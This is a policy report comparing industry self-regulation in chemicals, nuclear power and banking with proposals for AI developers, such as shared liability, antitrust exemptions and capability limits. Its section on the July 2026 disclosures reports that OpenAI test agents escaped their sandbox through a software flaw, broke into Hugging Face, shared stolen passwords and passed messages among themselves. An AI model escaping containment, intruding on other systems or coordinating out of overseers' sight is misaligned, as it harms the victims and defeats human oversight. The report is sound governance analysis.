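Gunningham proposed that officials stop regularly inspecting companies in Responsible Care, review those companies' own monitoring and outside audits instead, and concentrate on non-members. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, seems to have moved partly in this direction. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones.

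Li and Khanna focused on planned inspections because every other type responds to something happening at the plant, such as an accident, complaint or referral. Members were still at least as likely as other companies to be inspected overall, so the relief was limited.

Still, only members received this benefit, and they did not have to perform better to get it. This gave careless companies a reason to join and to stay. It could also have made expulsion a more serious threat, if the association had been willing to expel members. The US program did not require outside audits until 2005, so any relief before then came without one of the main safeguards Gunningham wanted.

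### Companies that left or stood apart

The clearest early case of splintering was in Australia, where the Australian Chemical Specialty Manufacturers Association, which represented many smaller companies, joined Responsible Care and then withdrew completely. It objected to the cost and to a community right-to-know code that might have forced its members to disclose commercially sensitive information. One person in the industry had told Gunningham that companies would "drop it like a hot brick" once they understood the expense.

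Smaller American companies also got an alternative around 2005, when the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) set up its own program, ChemStewards. Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* reports that about two dozen companies belonged to both associations and would not have to run both programs. ChemStewards still required most participants to undergo outside reviews, and it divided them into tiers with different obligations.

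Other companies wanted to stand out. In the early 1990s, Monsanto was already publishing an annual report on its progress toward its own environmental targets. By 2002, Li and colleagues write, the association recognized that companies had begun to differentiate themselves from Responsible Care. They do not say which companies or how many, so it is unclear whether the best performers were distancing themselves or members in general no longer found the name useful.

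Compulsory certification was partly a response to this. It gave careful companies a more credible way to show that they were careful, but it also raised the cost of membership, which had driven the Australian firms out. The American Chemistry Council states that all its members still implement Responsible Care. Companies unwilling to do so can remain outside the association. The association's executives have no say over how those companies run their plants, but may still share the blame if a plant explodes.

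## Case comparisons with nuclear power, chlorine and banking

For most of Responsible Care's first two decades, the US chemical association did little to punish careless members. Two other groups policed themselves much more strictly. US nuclear power companies set up an inspection body that every operator belongs to. Commercial banks in nineteenth-century New York audited one another and lent to members in trouble. Both groups were smaller than the chemical association, and their members had a good chance of spotting a careless company before it harmed the rest.

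### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission on the accident called for strict federal standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit funded by its members' dues. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in detail for its 2011 report because it wanted oil companies to create a similar organization.

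The nuclear operators had much the same worry as the chemical companies had after Bhopal. Joseph Rees, who later wrote about Responsible Care, called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because each operator's future depended on how the others ran their plants. He writes, in a passage quoted by the oil spill commission, that the industry united "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Only one company's reactor had failed, but the commission blames the reaction to that accident for keeping the US industry from expanding for more than thirty years.

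Operators also shared some financial liability, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires all of them to contribute when the damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about federal nuclear regulation, argues that the accident made operators notice that the act had turned them into "the effective insurers of each other". Part of the penalty they shared was therefore a legal obligation that did not depend on public opinion.

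Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2015 set of slides, INPO's former chief executive Ellis attributes the change to the shared crisis, one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. Some members still challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Senior executives reviewed the organization and gave it more authority.

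### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years. In 2010 there were 66 sites, with 104 reactors and 26 operators. An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spends two weeks analyzing data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watch staff respond to problems in a simulator and, where possible, watch the plant start up or shut down.

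INPO's inspection teams examine equipment, workers' exposure to radiation and how people behave, as well as a company's written procedures, which were the main concern of Responsible Care's reviewers. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want staff merely to tick boxes. It matches the industry's salaries so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or almost $1 million for each reactor.

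INPO then grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them all the grades. An executive whose site received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but as of 2010 INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites receive a 1, and INPO congratulates only those sites at the larger conference dinner. A former executive compared the top grade to an Academy Award.

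Nuclear executives see grades from inspectors who have been inside every plant, while chemical executives for years had only self-assessments. Utilities also have a reason to help each other as well as criticize, and those with good records may lend staff to those with poor ones.

The grades affect what a utility pays for insurance. Plant owners insure against damage and lost power at their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer can view INPO's grades at least once a year, and it charges less for the best sites. A utility that left INPO would have to notify the insurer and show how it would arrange equally good oversight. No utility had left when the oil spill commission reported, and the commission expected that if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its coverage. A nuclear operator therefore risks losing its insurance if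 it leaves INPO, while a chemical company could leave Responsible Care with little penalty.

The public does not see INPO's grades. INPO removes plants' names from the lessons it circulates, and it once fought a nine-year legal battle to keep its reports private, arguing that plant staff speak more freely in confidence. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused. This secrecy keeps neighbors from learning that a plant is dangerous. However, when INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can order a shutdown.

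### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO's hardest early test was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more detailed letters about its concerns. According to the oil spill commission, these concerns prompted the federal regulator to order the plant shut down.

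Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan to restart the reactors. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

People from other utilities had helped remove the leaders of a company in their own industry, and no comparable case is known in Responsible Care. But INPO needed the regulator's help, because its own inspections, meetings and letters had not been enough to make Philadelphia Electric fix the plant. At least three years passed between the first reports and the executives' removal.

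Reporting the plant to the regulator was also less risky for the other operators than exposing it to the public would have been, because the regulator could shut down one plant and leave the others running. In the example of ten parties, a witness that reports an incident shares in the collective penalty. An outside authority that can punish a single member makes it easier for the rest to speak up.

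### Whether INPO made plants safer

Nuclear plants' records improved considerably after INPO's founding. The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level. Ellis shows that from 2007 to 2014 the typical US reactor was available to produce roughly 91% or 92% of its maximum output.

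Other factors could explain some of this. Federal oversight also changed after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their existing reactors. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly earns more money, so its owner has a reason to run it well even if nobody blames it for other companies' accidents. Because every US operator belongs to INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they did for Responsible Care. The worst accidents are also too rare to show a trend, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures.

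INPO did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the fall of 2001, federal inspectors were worried enough about corrosion at the plant to draft an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in its steel vessel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the regulator for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

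INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement, though the industry-wide figures can't show how much. At Peach Bottom, it found serious problems and kept pressing until the company's leadership changed.

### Why INPO is hard to copy

Ellis lists several advantages that nuclear operators had over other industries. They served different regions and competed little. Their technology was nearly identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. A single accident had also threatened them all. Refineries, oil explorers and the medical industry have looked into creating a similar body, but most lack some of these advantages. Oil companies, for instance, use varied and changing technology and worry that inspectors would reveal their methods to competitors.

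The oil spill commission thought an institute for offshore drilling could still work if it stayed independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. The association writes technical standards, many of which the government has adopted as regulations, but it also lobbies against rules that would cost its members money. One industry representative told the commission that the association's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The US chemical association also both wrote standards and lobbied, whereas INPO does not lobby.

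Electric utilities were less successful at policing the disposal of coal ash, a toxic waste from power plants. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules, the utilities relied on a voluntary plan from their own industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced its involvement. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Nuclear operators are electric utilities too, so a general habit of cooperation in the power industry can't explain INPO's success. The nuclear regulator's continued involvement is a better explanation, although a coal ash spill also threatened other utilities much less than a meltdown did.

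### When the worst member decides the outcome

One meltdown stopped the nuclear industry's growth, and a second in the same year might have added little to the damage. Economists call a shared benefit that depends on the worst contributor a weakest-link good. A standard example is a dike around an island, where each landowner builds one section and the sea comes in over the lowest.

European chlorine producers faced a problem of this kind when critics accused them of being unsafe, and they acted together to restore their reputation. Management scholars have used the case to argue that industry reputations are increasingly weakest-link goods. One plausible reason is that activists can discredit a whole industry by drawing attention to its worst plant. In the strictest version, the reputation R of a group with n members is equal to the lowest level of care, e, that any of them takes:

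R = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A company then gains nothing by taking more care than the worst member. Each company does best to match the least careful of the others, up to the point where more care would cost more than it was worth. The companies may all be careful or all careless, depending on what they expect of one another.

A less strict version of the ten parties' problem shows the same pattern. Each careless party still has a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year, and care still costs 2. But now suppose that every party loses 30 in any year with at least one incident, no matter how many there are. If k of the other parties are careless, a party that takes care saves itself

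30 × 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ

The last factor is the chance that none of the other careless parties causes an incident that year, since care makes no difference if one of them does. Taking care saves a party 3 when all nine others are careful, but only about 1.2 when all nine are careless, which is less than care costs. A party gains by taking care if no more than three of the others are careless.

The parties therefore have the kind of assurance problem Gunningham described, in which once enough of them are careful, the rest will want to be careful too. If losses just added up, being careful would reduce a party's losses by the same amount whatever the others did.

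Policing also becomes more worthwhile as a group improves. When all ten parties are careless, each gains about 1.2 if one reforms, but when only one is still careless, each gains 3 if it reforms. This fits the practice at INPO, where one chief executive said the meetings get "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". INPO also gives a poorly performing plant extra attention and arranges help from other plants.

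The same arithmetic can lead a group to give up. If four of the ten parties refuse to take care, each of the other six would save slightly less by taking care than the 2 it costs, so none of them would do it. An industry with many companies outside its association is vulnerable to this, because members may decide that their own efforts can't protect them from the outsiders.

### Banks that audited and rescued one another

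Banks share a reputation because most depositors can't judge whether a particular bank is sound. After one bank fails, people may withdraw their money from others. Even a solvent bank can then fail if it has to sell its assets quickly at low prices to raise cash. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram describe how New York's banks dealt with this danger before the United States had a central bank.

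The New York Clearing House Association began in 1853 as a central place for banks to settle the checks and notes they held against one another. This routine cooperation gave bankers a forum where they could also agree on rules. In its early years the association pooled members' reserves, which encouraged free-riding because cautious banks got no reward for their contributions and reckless ones could take bigger risks.

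From the 1870s the association used loan certificates instead. In a panic, a member could borrow certificates and use them to settle its debts to other banks, which left it more cash for depositors. The borrower paid 6% to 10% interest to the banks that lent to it, so cautious banks earned something by helping and troubled banks had a reason to borrow no more than they needed.

Members had to keep high reserves and report on their condition every week. The association could audit a bank at any time, for example after hearing a rumor about it. Existing members voted on applicants, and the association could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. While it regulated the market, the association had only 50 to 60 members, all in one city, and bankers knew enough to value one another's assets.

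Yue and Ingram report that, after correcting for self-selection, membership in the association reduced a bank's failure rate by 56%. While the association regulated, Manhattan commercial banks as a whole failed less often than before, and no more often than under government regulation after 1914. The association issued loan certificates eight times before the panic of 1907 and lost nothing on them.

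The 56% reduction combines the effects of policing and rescue. A member may have survived because the association had made it careful, or because it could borrow certificates when depositors panicked. Members avoided very risky business, which suggests that policing contributed. The comparison over time is weaker evidence because the economy changed in many other ways between 1853 and 1914.

Rescue also made expulsion a serious threat, because a bank that lost its membership might not survive the next panic. The banks could therefore discipline one another with little help from the government.

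They could also use this power against competitors. States had originally chartered trust companies to manage wealthy people's money, but from the late 1890s these companies increasingly competed with banks for deposits and loans. The association excluded them, and its refusal to help them in the panic of 1907 made the crisis much worse. In *The Failure of Private Regulation*, Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013) blame powerful elites' control of the association. They argue that it began as a way to coordinate banks and limit panics, but that large banks came to use it to promote their own interests at the expense of rivals outside it.

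The banks' association policed only its own members, but trust companies outside it could also cause a panic. Helping the trust companies would have supported competitors that had not followed the association's rules, but refusing put the whole market at risk. The government ended the association's role as a regulator when it created the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1914.

### Expulsion and who joins

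The threat of expulsion can affect who joins a group as well as how its members behave. A company with a poor record may want the protection of membership, but it will gain little if the association is likely to discover its record and expel it. Lenox argues that programs without explicit penalties are prone to adverse selection, and he doubts that informal pressure could have prevented this problem in Responsible Care. He draws on several studies of industry programs, including a 2003 study with Nash that compared four trade associations.

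Penalties varied widely among the four associations that Nash described in 2002. The US textile manufacturers' code was optional, and about a third of members took part. Many of those participants supplied clothing brands with their own codes, such as The Gap and Levi's. The forestry association required its members to adopt a code but left outside verification optional. The other two associations represented chemical manufacturers and chemical distributors, and the distributors' association was much stricter.

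Four programs are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion. The distributors, for instance, had to satisfy the manufacturers that supplied them, and the textile companies wanted to distinguish themselves from foreign competitors. Either program might have attracted relatively careful companies regardless of its penalties.

Expulsion may also improve an association's membership without making the industry safer. An expelled distributor could still handle chemicals, and customers might not learn of the expulsion because the association would not name the companies it had expelled. If the distributor then had an accident, the public could still blame distributors in general. INPO largely avoids this problem because every US operator is a member and would find it very hard to leave.

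### The cases compared

INPO and the Clearing House both had few members, inspectors who understood the business, and a benefit that members could not easily replace. Because these conditions occurred together, the cases can't show which mattered most. They suggest that a group can do without a strong outside regulator if its members control something that a careless company needs to survive. The New York banks controlled emergency loans. INPO's members could raise a careless operator's insurance costs, but at Peach Bottom they still needed the government to shut down the reactors.

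| Group | Members | Visibility of conduct to peers | Sanctions | Outside regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the US, before compulsory audits | 191 in 2000 | Low: self-assessments and optional reviews | Embarrassment; no recorded expulsions | Government regulated plants but did not enforce the code | Pollution fell no faster than at other companies; effect on accidents uncertain |
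| US chemical distributors | More than 120 audited by April 2000 | Moderate: compulsory outside audits of management systems | Suspension and expulsion | Government rules, plus suppliers that could stop dealing with a careless distributor | At least twelve expulsions; effect on environmental performance unknown when Nash wrote |
| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010 | High: long inspections by experts, with grades shown to chief executives | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance, referral to the regulator | A federal regulator that could shut plants | Much better safety indicators; INPO's share of the credit unclear |
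| New York Clearing House | 50 to 60 banks | High: weekly reports and audits at any time | Suspension, expulsion and loss of emergency loans | Little government help in panics before 1914 | Members' failure rate 56% lower; refusal to help trust companies worsened the 1907 panic |

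## Self-regulation and shared liability among AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems partly share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Their reputations for ability are mostly separate, because a customer who gets a poor answer from OpenAI's ChatGPT can ask Anthropic's Claude the same question and compare. Safety is harder to compare because serious failures are rare. A company cannot easily show that its system is less likely to cause one, so an incident at one company may make people wary of AI in general.

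AI developers resemble chemical producers much more closely than AI systems do. They have executives, lawyers and assets, and they can sign agreements and pay damages. Their interests may also conflict with those of a misaligned AI, since a developer usually wants to know if its system is pursuing unintended aims and the system may have a reason to hide this. The conduct of AI companies is therefore evidence about how companies respond to a shared penalty, but it provides little direct evidence about how AI systems would.

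### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has a joint safety nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Forum has a fund for independent safety research and that its members exchange information under a voluntary arrangement announced in March 2025. It adds that very few details of how the exchange works are public. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging what a member must report, whether anyone checks it, or whether the Forum could punish a member that withheld something. A voluntary exchange is more like the early meetings of Responsible Care executives than like INPO's inspections.

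Felstead thinks direct agreements between companies could go further than the Forum and include binding commitments. Companies could test one another's models, report near misses to each other, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Such tests can give a company direct evidence about a rival's model, a kind of evidence that chemical executives lacked about one another's plants.

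*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are internal and external, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A company can police itself without learning anything about its competitors, so the accord does not necessarily lead companies to police one another.

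### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to delay a product may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. Felstead examines four concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A joint pause most directly raises the concern about restricting output. Sharing reports of safety incidents is probably easier to defend, but a detailed report could reveal a company's methods or plans.

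Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Until that year, the two federal antitrust agencies jointly held that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit when they do. Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation modelled on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing.

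US courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) thinks that genuine safety agreements would plausibly pass this test, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. An exemption would need careful limits, because companies that could lawfully agree to hold back a dangerous model might also agree to hold back a safe one that threatened their profits. Even with an exemption, AI companies might not discipline one another, since antitrust law was only part of the reason the chemical association never expelled a careless member.

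### How shared residual liability would work

Friedman wants to give AI companies a financial reason to watch each other. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against an insolvent competitor. Nuclear operators already have a similar obligation under the Price-Anderson Act.

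The proposal responds to what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage and that one estimate of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States is $16 trillion. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its lead. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as saying he stopped "dragging my feet" on AI because he had concluded that it was happening whether or not he took part.

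Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. In symbols, company i would pay

Sᵢ = (rᵢ / R) × (D − C)

where D is the total damage, C is what the responsible company can pay, rᵢ is company i's risk score and R is the sum of the scores of all the companies that must contribute. Suppose a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the company that caused it can pay $20 billion. Four others, with risk scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, must cover the remaining $80 billion. They pay $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and $10 billion.

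These payments give each company a reason to monitor the others. If the four could lower the yearly chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point, together they would save an expected $800 million a year. The largest would save $400 million of this and each of the smallest $100 million. As in the example of ten parties, the smallest might therefore leave the monitoring to the largest unless all four funded a common inspector.

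Friedman expects companies to respond with safety agreements, outside audits and shared tools for detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems. They might also form mutual insurers, as many large US law firms have done, and these insurers could offer more coverage to members with better safety practices. He would leave the choice of method to the companies because they know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

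A company couldn't reduce this penalty by advertising well or reassuring its neighbors, as it could with a collective loss of reputation. It also couldn't escape the penalty by leaving a trade association, although developers outside the reach of US law might not have to pay. But if a catastrophe cost trillions of dollars, the whole industry might be unable to pay, and further damage would then cost the companies nothing more. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely held the first company responsible, the others would have little to fear.

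### Objections to sharing the bill

Friedman gives most attention to the worry that a company would take more risks if its competitors had to share the cost. His preferred safeguard is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. In the example, that company would still lose its entire $20 billion. If competitors instead had to start paying once damages reached $10 billion, the company would lose half as much and have half the financial incentive to prevent the catastrophe.

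Friedman nevertheless sees a case for starting earlier, because bankruptcy could interrupt a company's safety research or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. Instead of going bankrupt, the company might have to repay the others over time or lose access to government grants. He argues that any remaining recklessness would give competitors more reason to restrain the company. That helps only if they can see what it is doing and have some way to stop it.

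Careful companies might also pay too much. Friedman says safer companies would owe less, but he suggests estimating risk by computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. A large company that tested its models thoroughly could owe more than a small one that barely tested them, and could lower its share more reliably by shrinking than by being more careful.

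Counting safety incidents in the formula would reward care more directly, but it would also give companies a reason to hide incidents, since each one they reported would raise their bill. Companies might also conceal evidence after a catastrophe. They could not hide a pandemic, but a competitor with evidence that a particular AI system had helped cause it might keep quiet, because it would have to pay if a court reached the same conclusion. Near misses, however, trigger no payments, so if the formula ignored them, competitors would gain by learning about them early and pressing for repairs.

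Finally, companies that monitor one another could use their meetings and standards to exclude rivals. A mutual insurer run by the largest developers might set conditions that new companies could not meet, much as New York's banks refused emergency loans to trust companies. Friedman's antitrust exemption would make such abuse harder to challenge unless it covered only genuine safety measures.

### Self-regulation under government supervision

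A different proposal would give formal authority to an industry body supervised by a government agency. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the idea from US stock exchanges and FINRA, a private organization that regulates brokerage firms under federal supervision. Each AI company would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Safety researchers on loan from the companies could help write the rules for audits. The body could require expert testing before a company released a model. Industry funding would let it pay market wages.

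The staff loans, competitive salaries and joint funding resemble INPO's arrangements. Under shared liability, companies would have to set up inspections themselves and might not agree on how strict to make them.

Large companies might still control the body through their board seats and their staff on its committees. Mark replies that these companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least include government and outsiders. That would make the process more open, but the inspectors might still be lenient. Their strictness would depend largely on the number of independent directors and the penalties the body could impose, and Mark leaves many details of its governance open. The nuclear industry combines shared liability with inspection, which suggests that the two proposals are compatible, and Friedman intends his to work alongside other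 regulation.

### The July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The systems were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off, and were looking for the answers. According to OpenAI (2026), the test gave them no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for installing software.

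Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly. It detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked the two events the next day, then told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. It was quick to admit its role once it knew, but by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it. The episode therefore cannot show whether OpenAI would have been as open about a failure that no outsider had noticed.

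OpenAI did later publish details that reflected badly on itself. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams had seen agents (AI systems working on tasks by themselves) leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. The company paused some training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

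According to the same account, many of the agents shared stolen passwords with one another and divided up the work, but some refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In the messages OpenAI quotes, the agents that objected called the hacking unethical or outside their task, and did not mention a backlash against AI systems in general.

OpenAI received help from several organizations, none of which was a rival in developing the most capable models. Hugging Face worked with it on the investigation, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behavior.

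OpenAI also faced pressure to share what it had learned from security researchers, executives and "just about everyone in the AI industry" (Fortune, 2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). They wanted help from an outside authority, as INPO had needed at Peach Bottom. But these accounts don't show whether rival companies, acting as companies, criticized OpenAI over the break-in, helped it privately or stayed silent.

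In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, warns that companies might hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a company may know of a defect that outsiders cannot see. Parker thinks companies need both a reason to disclose such defects and credible penalties for failing to act.

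### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing the possibility of a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits on model capability and not cross them until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior.

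Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it always gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower scores are better. Developers often use the logarithm, called the loss:

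L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is an answer to the assurance problem that Gunningham saw in the chemical industry. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

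Companies' scores are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is about 2.8. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its average loss is about 1.4, though it predicted the word no better. A simple common limit could therefore stop Anthropic before it stopped an equally capable competitor.

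Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, thanked Pachocki, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Days earlier, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Kaplan criticized OpenAI's measure but not its safety record. His response was closer to cooperation than to policing, and it showed that one company's disclosure, made at some disadvantage to itself, can prompt another's.

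Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that loss measures only what a model learns in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and not what it gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article on his essay, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own data, thezvi observes, show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which supports Kaplan's objection.

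Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Companies would have to measure these in unreleased models, so competitors could rely on the results only if someone outside the company also had access to the models.

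## Experiments on collective penalties with people and language models

In an industry's records, the effect of a shared penalty is hard to separate from the effects of new laws, publicity and changes in technology. In a laboratory, researchers can set the penalty and record what each person does. Economists have run experiments that charge every polluter in a group when the group's total pollution exceeds a limit. Groups often bring the total close to the limit, but this depends on how the charge is set and whether members can talk to each other. Researchers have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into games about shared resources, though these games are much less like a backlash against AI than the pollution experiments are.

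### Charging everyone for the total

Fertilizer and soil wash into a river from many farms, so officials can measure the pollution in the water but can't easily tell which farm it came from. Farming contributed to 59% of the water quality problems reported in US rivers, according to 1998 data cited in *An Experimental Economics Examination of Incentive Mechanisms for Reducing Ambient Water Pollution*, an EPA summary of a research grant.

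The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the group's total. She published the idea in a journal in 1988, after Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, had set it out for a conference. In a simplified form, each polluter pays

T = t(X − L) + k if X is above L

T = t(X − L) if X is at or below L

Here X is the total pollution in the water, L is the limit, t is a rate per unit and k is a fixed fine. When the total is below the limit, the charge is negative and each polluter receives a subsidy. A regulator can use the rate alone, the fine alone or both.

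Segerson drew on Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), a theory of workers who produce something together while nobody can observe how hard each of them tries. If they divide everything they produce among themselves, a worker who tries harder does all of the extra work but gets only part of the gain, so they all do too little. Holmstrom's solution was to drop the requirement that the payments add up to what the team produced. An outsider, such as the firm's owner, can then penalize every worker when the team misses a target.

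Segerson's rate does the same for pollution by charging each polluter for all the damage from an extra unit, as if it were the only one responsible, so it gains nothing by leaving the cleanup to others. In the example of ten parties, every party would pay 100 for each incident instead of 10. All ten would then take care, but together they would lose 1,000 whenever an incident still happened.

The fixed fine works less reliably. When the others' pollution is just low enough for the group to meet the limit, any polluter that exceeds its share triggers the fine, so it has a reason to comply. But when the others pollute heavily, a single polluter can't bring the total under the limit, so it would waste money by trying. The group therefore has an assurance problem and may settle on full compliance or on none.

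Neither version is easy to set up. According to the grant summary, the information burden moves from the regulator to the polluters, who must know their own emissions and costs. But Segerson writes that the regulator still has to estimate those costs, the damage and how much each farm affects the water, or it will set the wrong charge. She also acknowledges that neither the rate nor the fine alone can reward a polluter for doing more than its share.

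### Six players and a limit of 150

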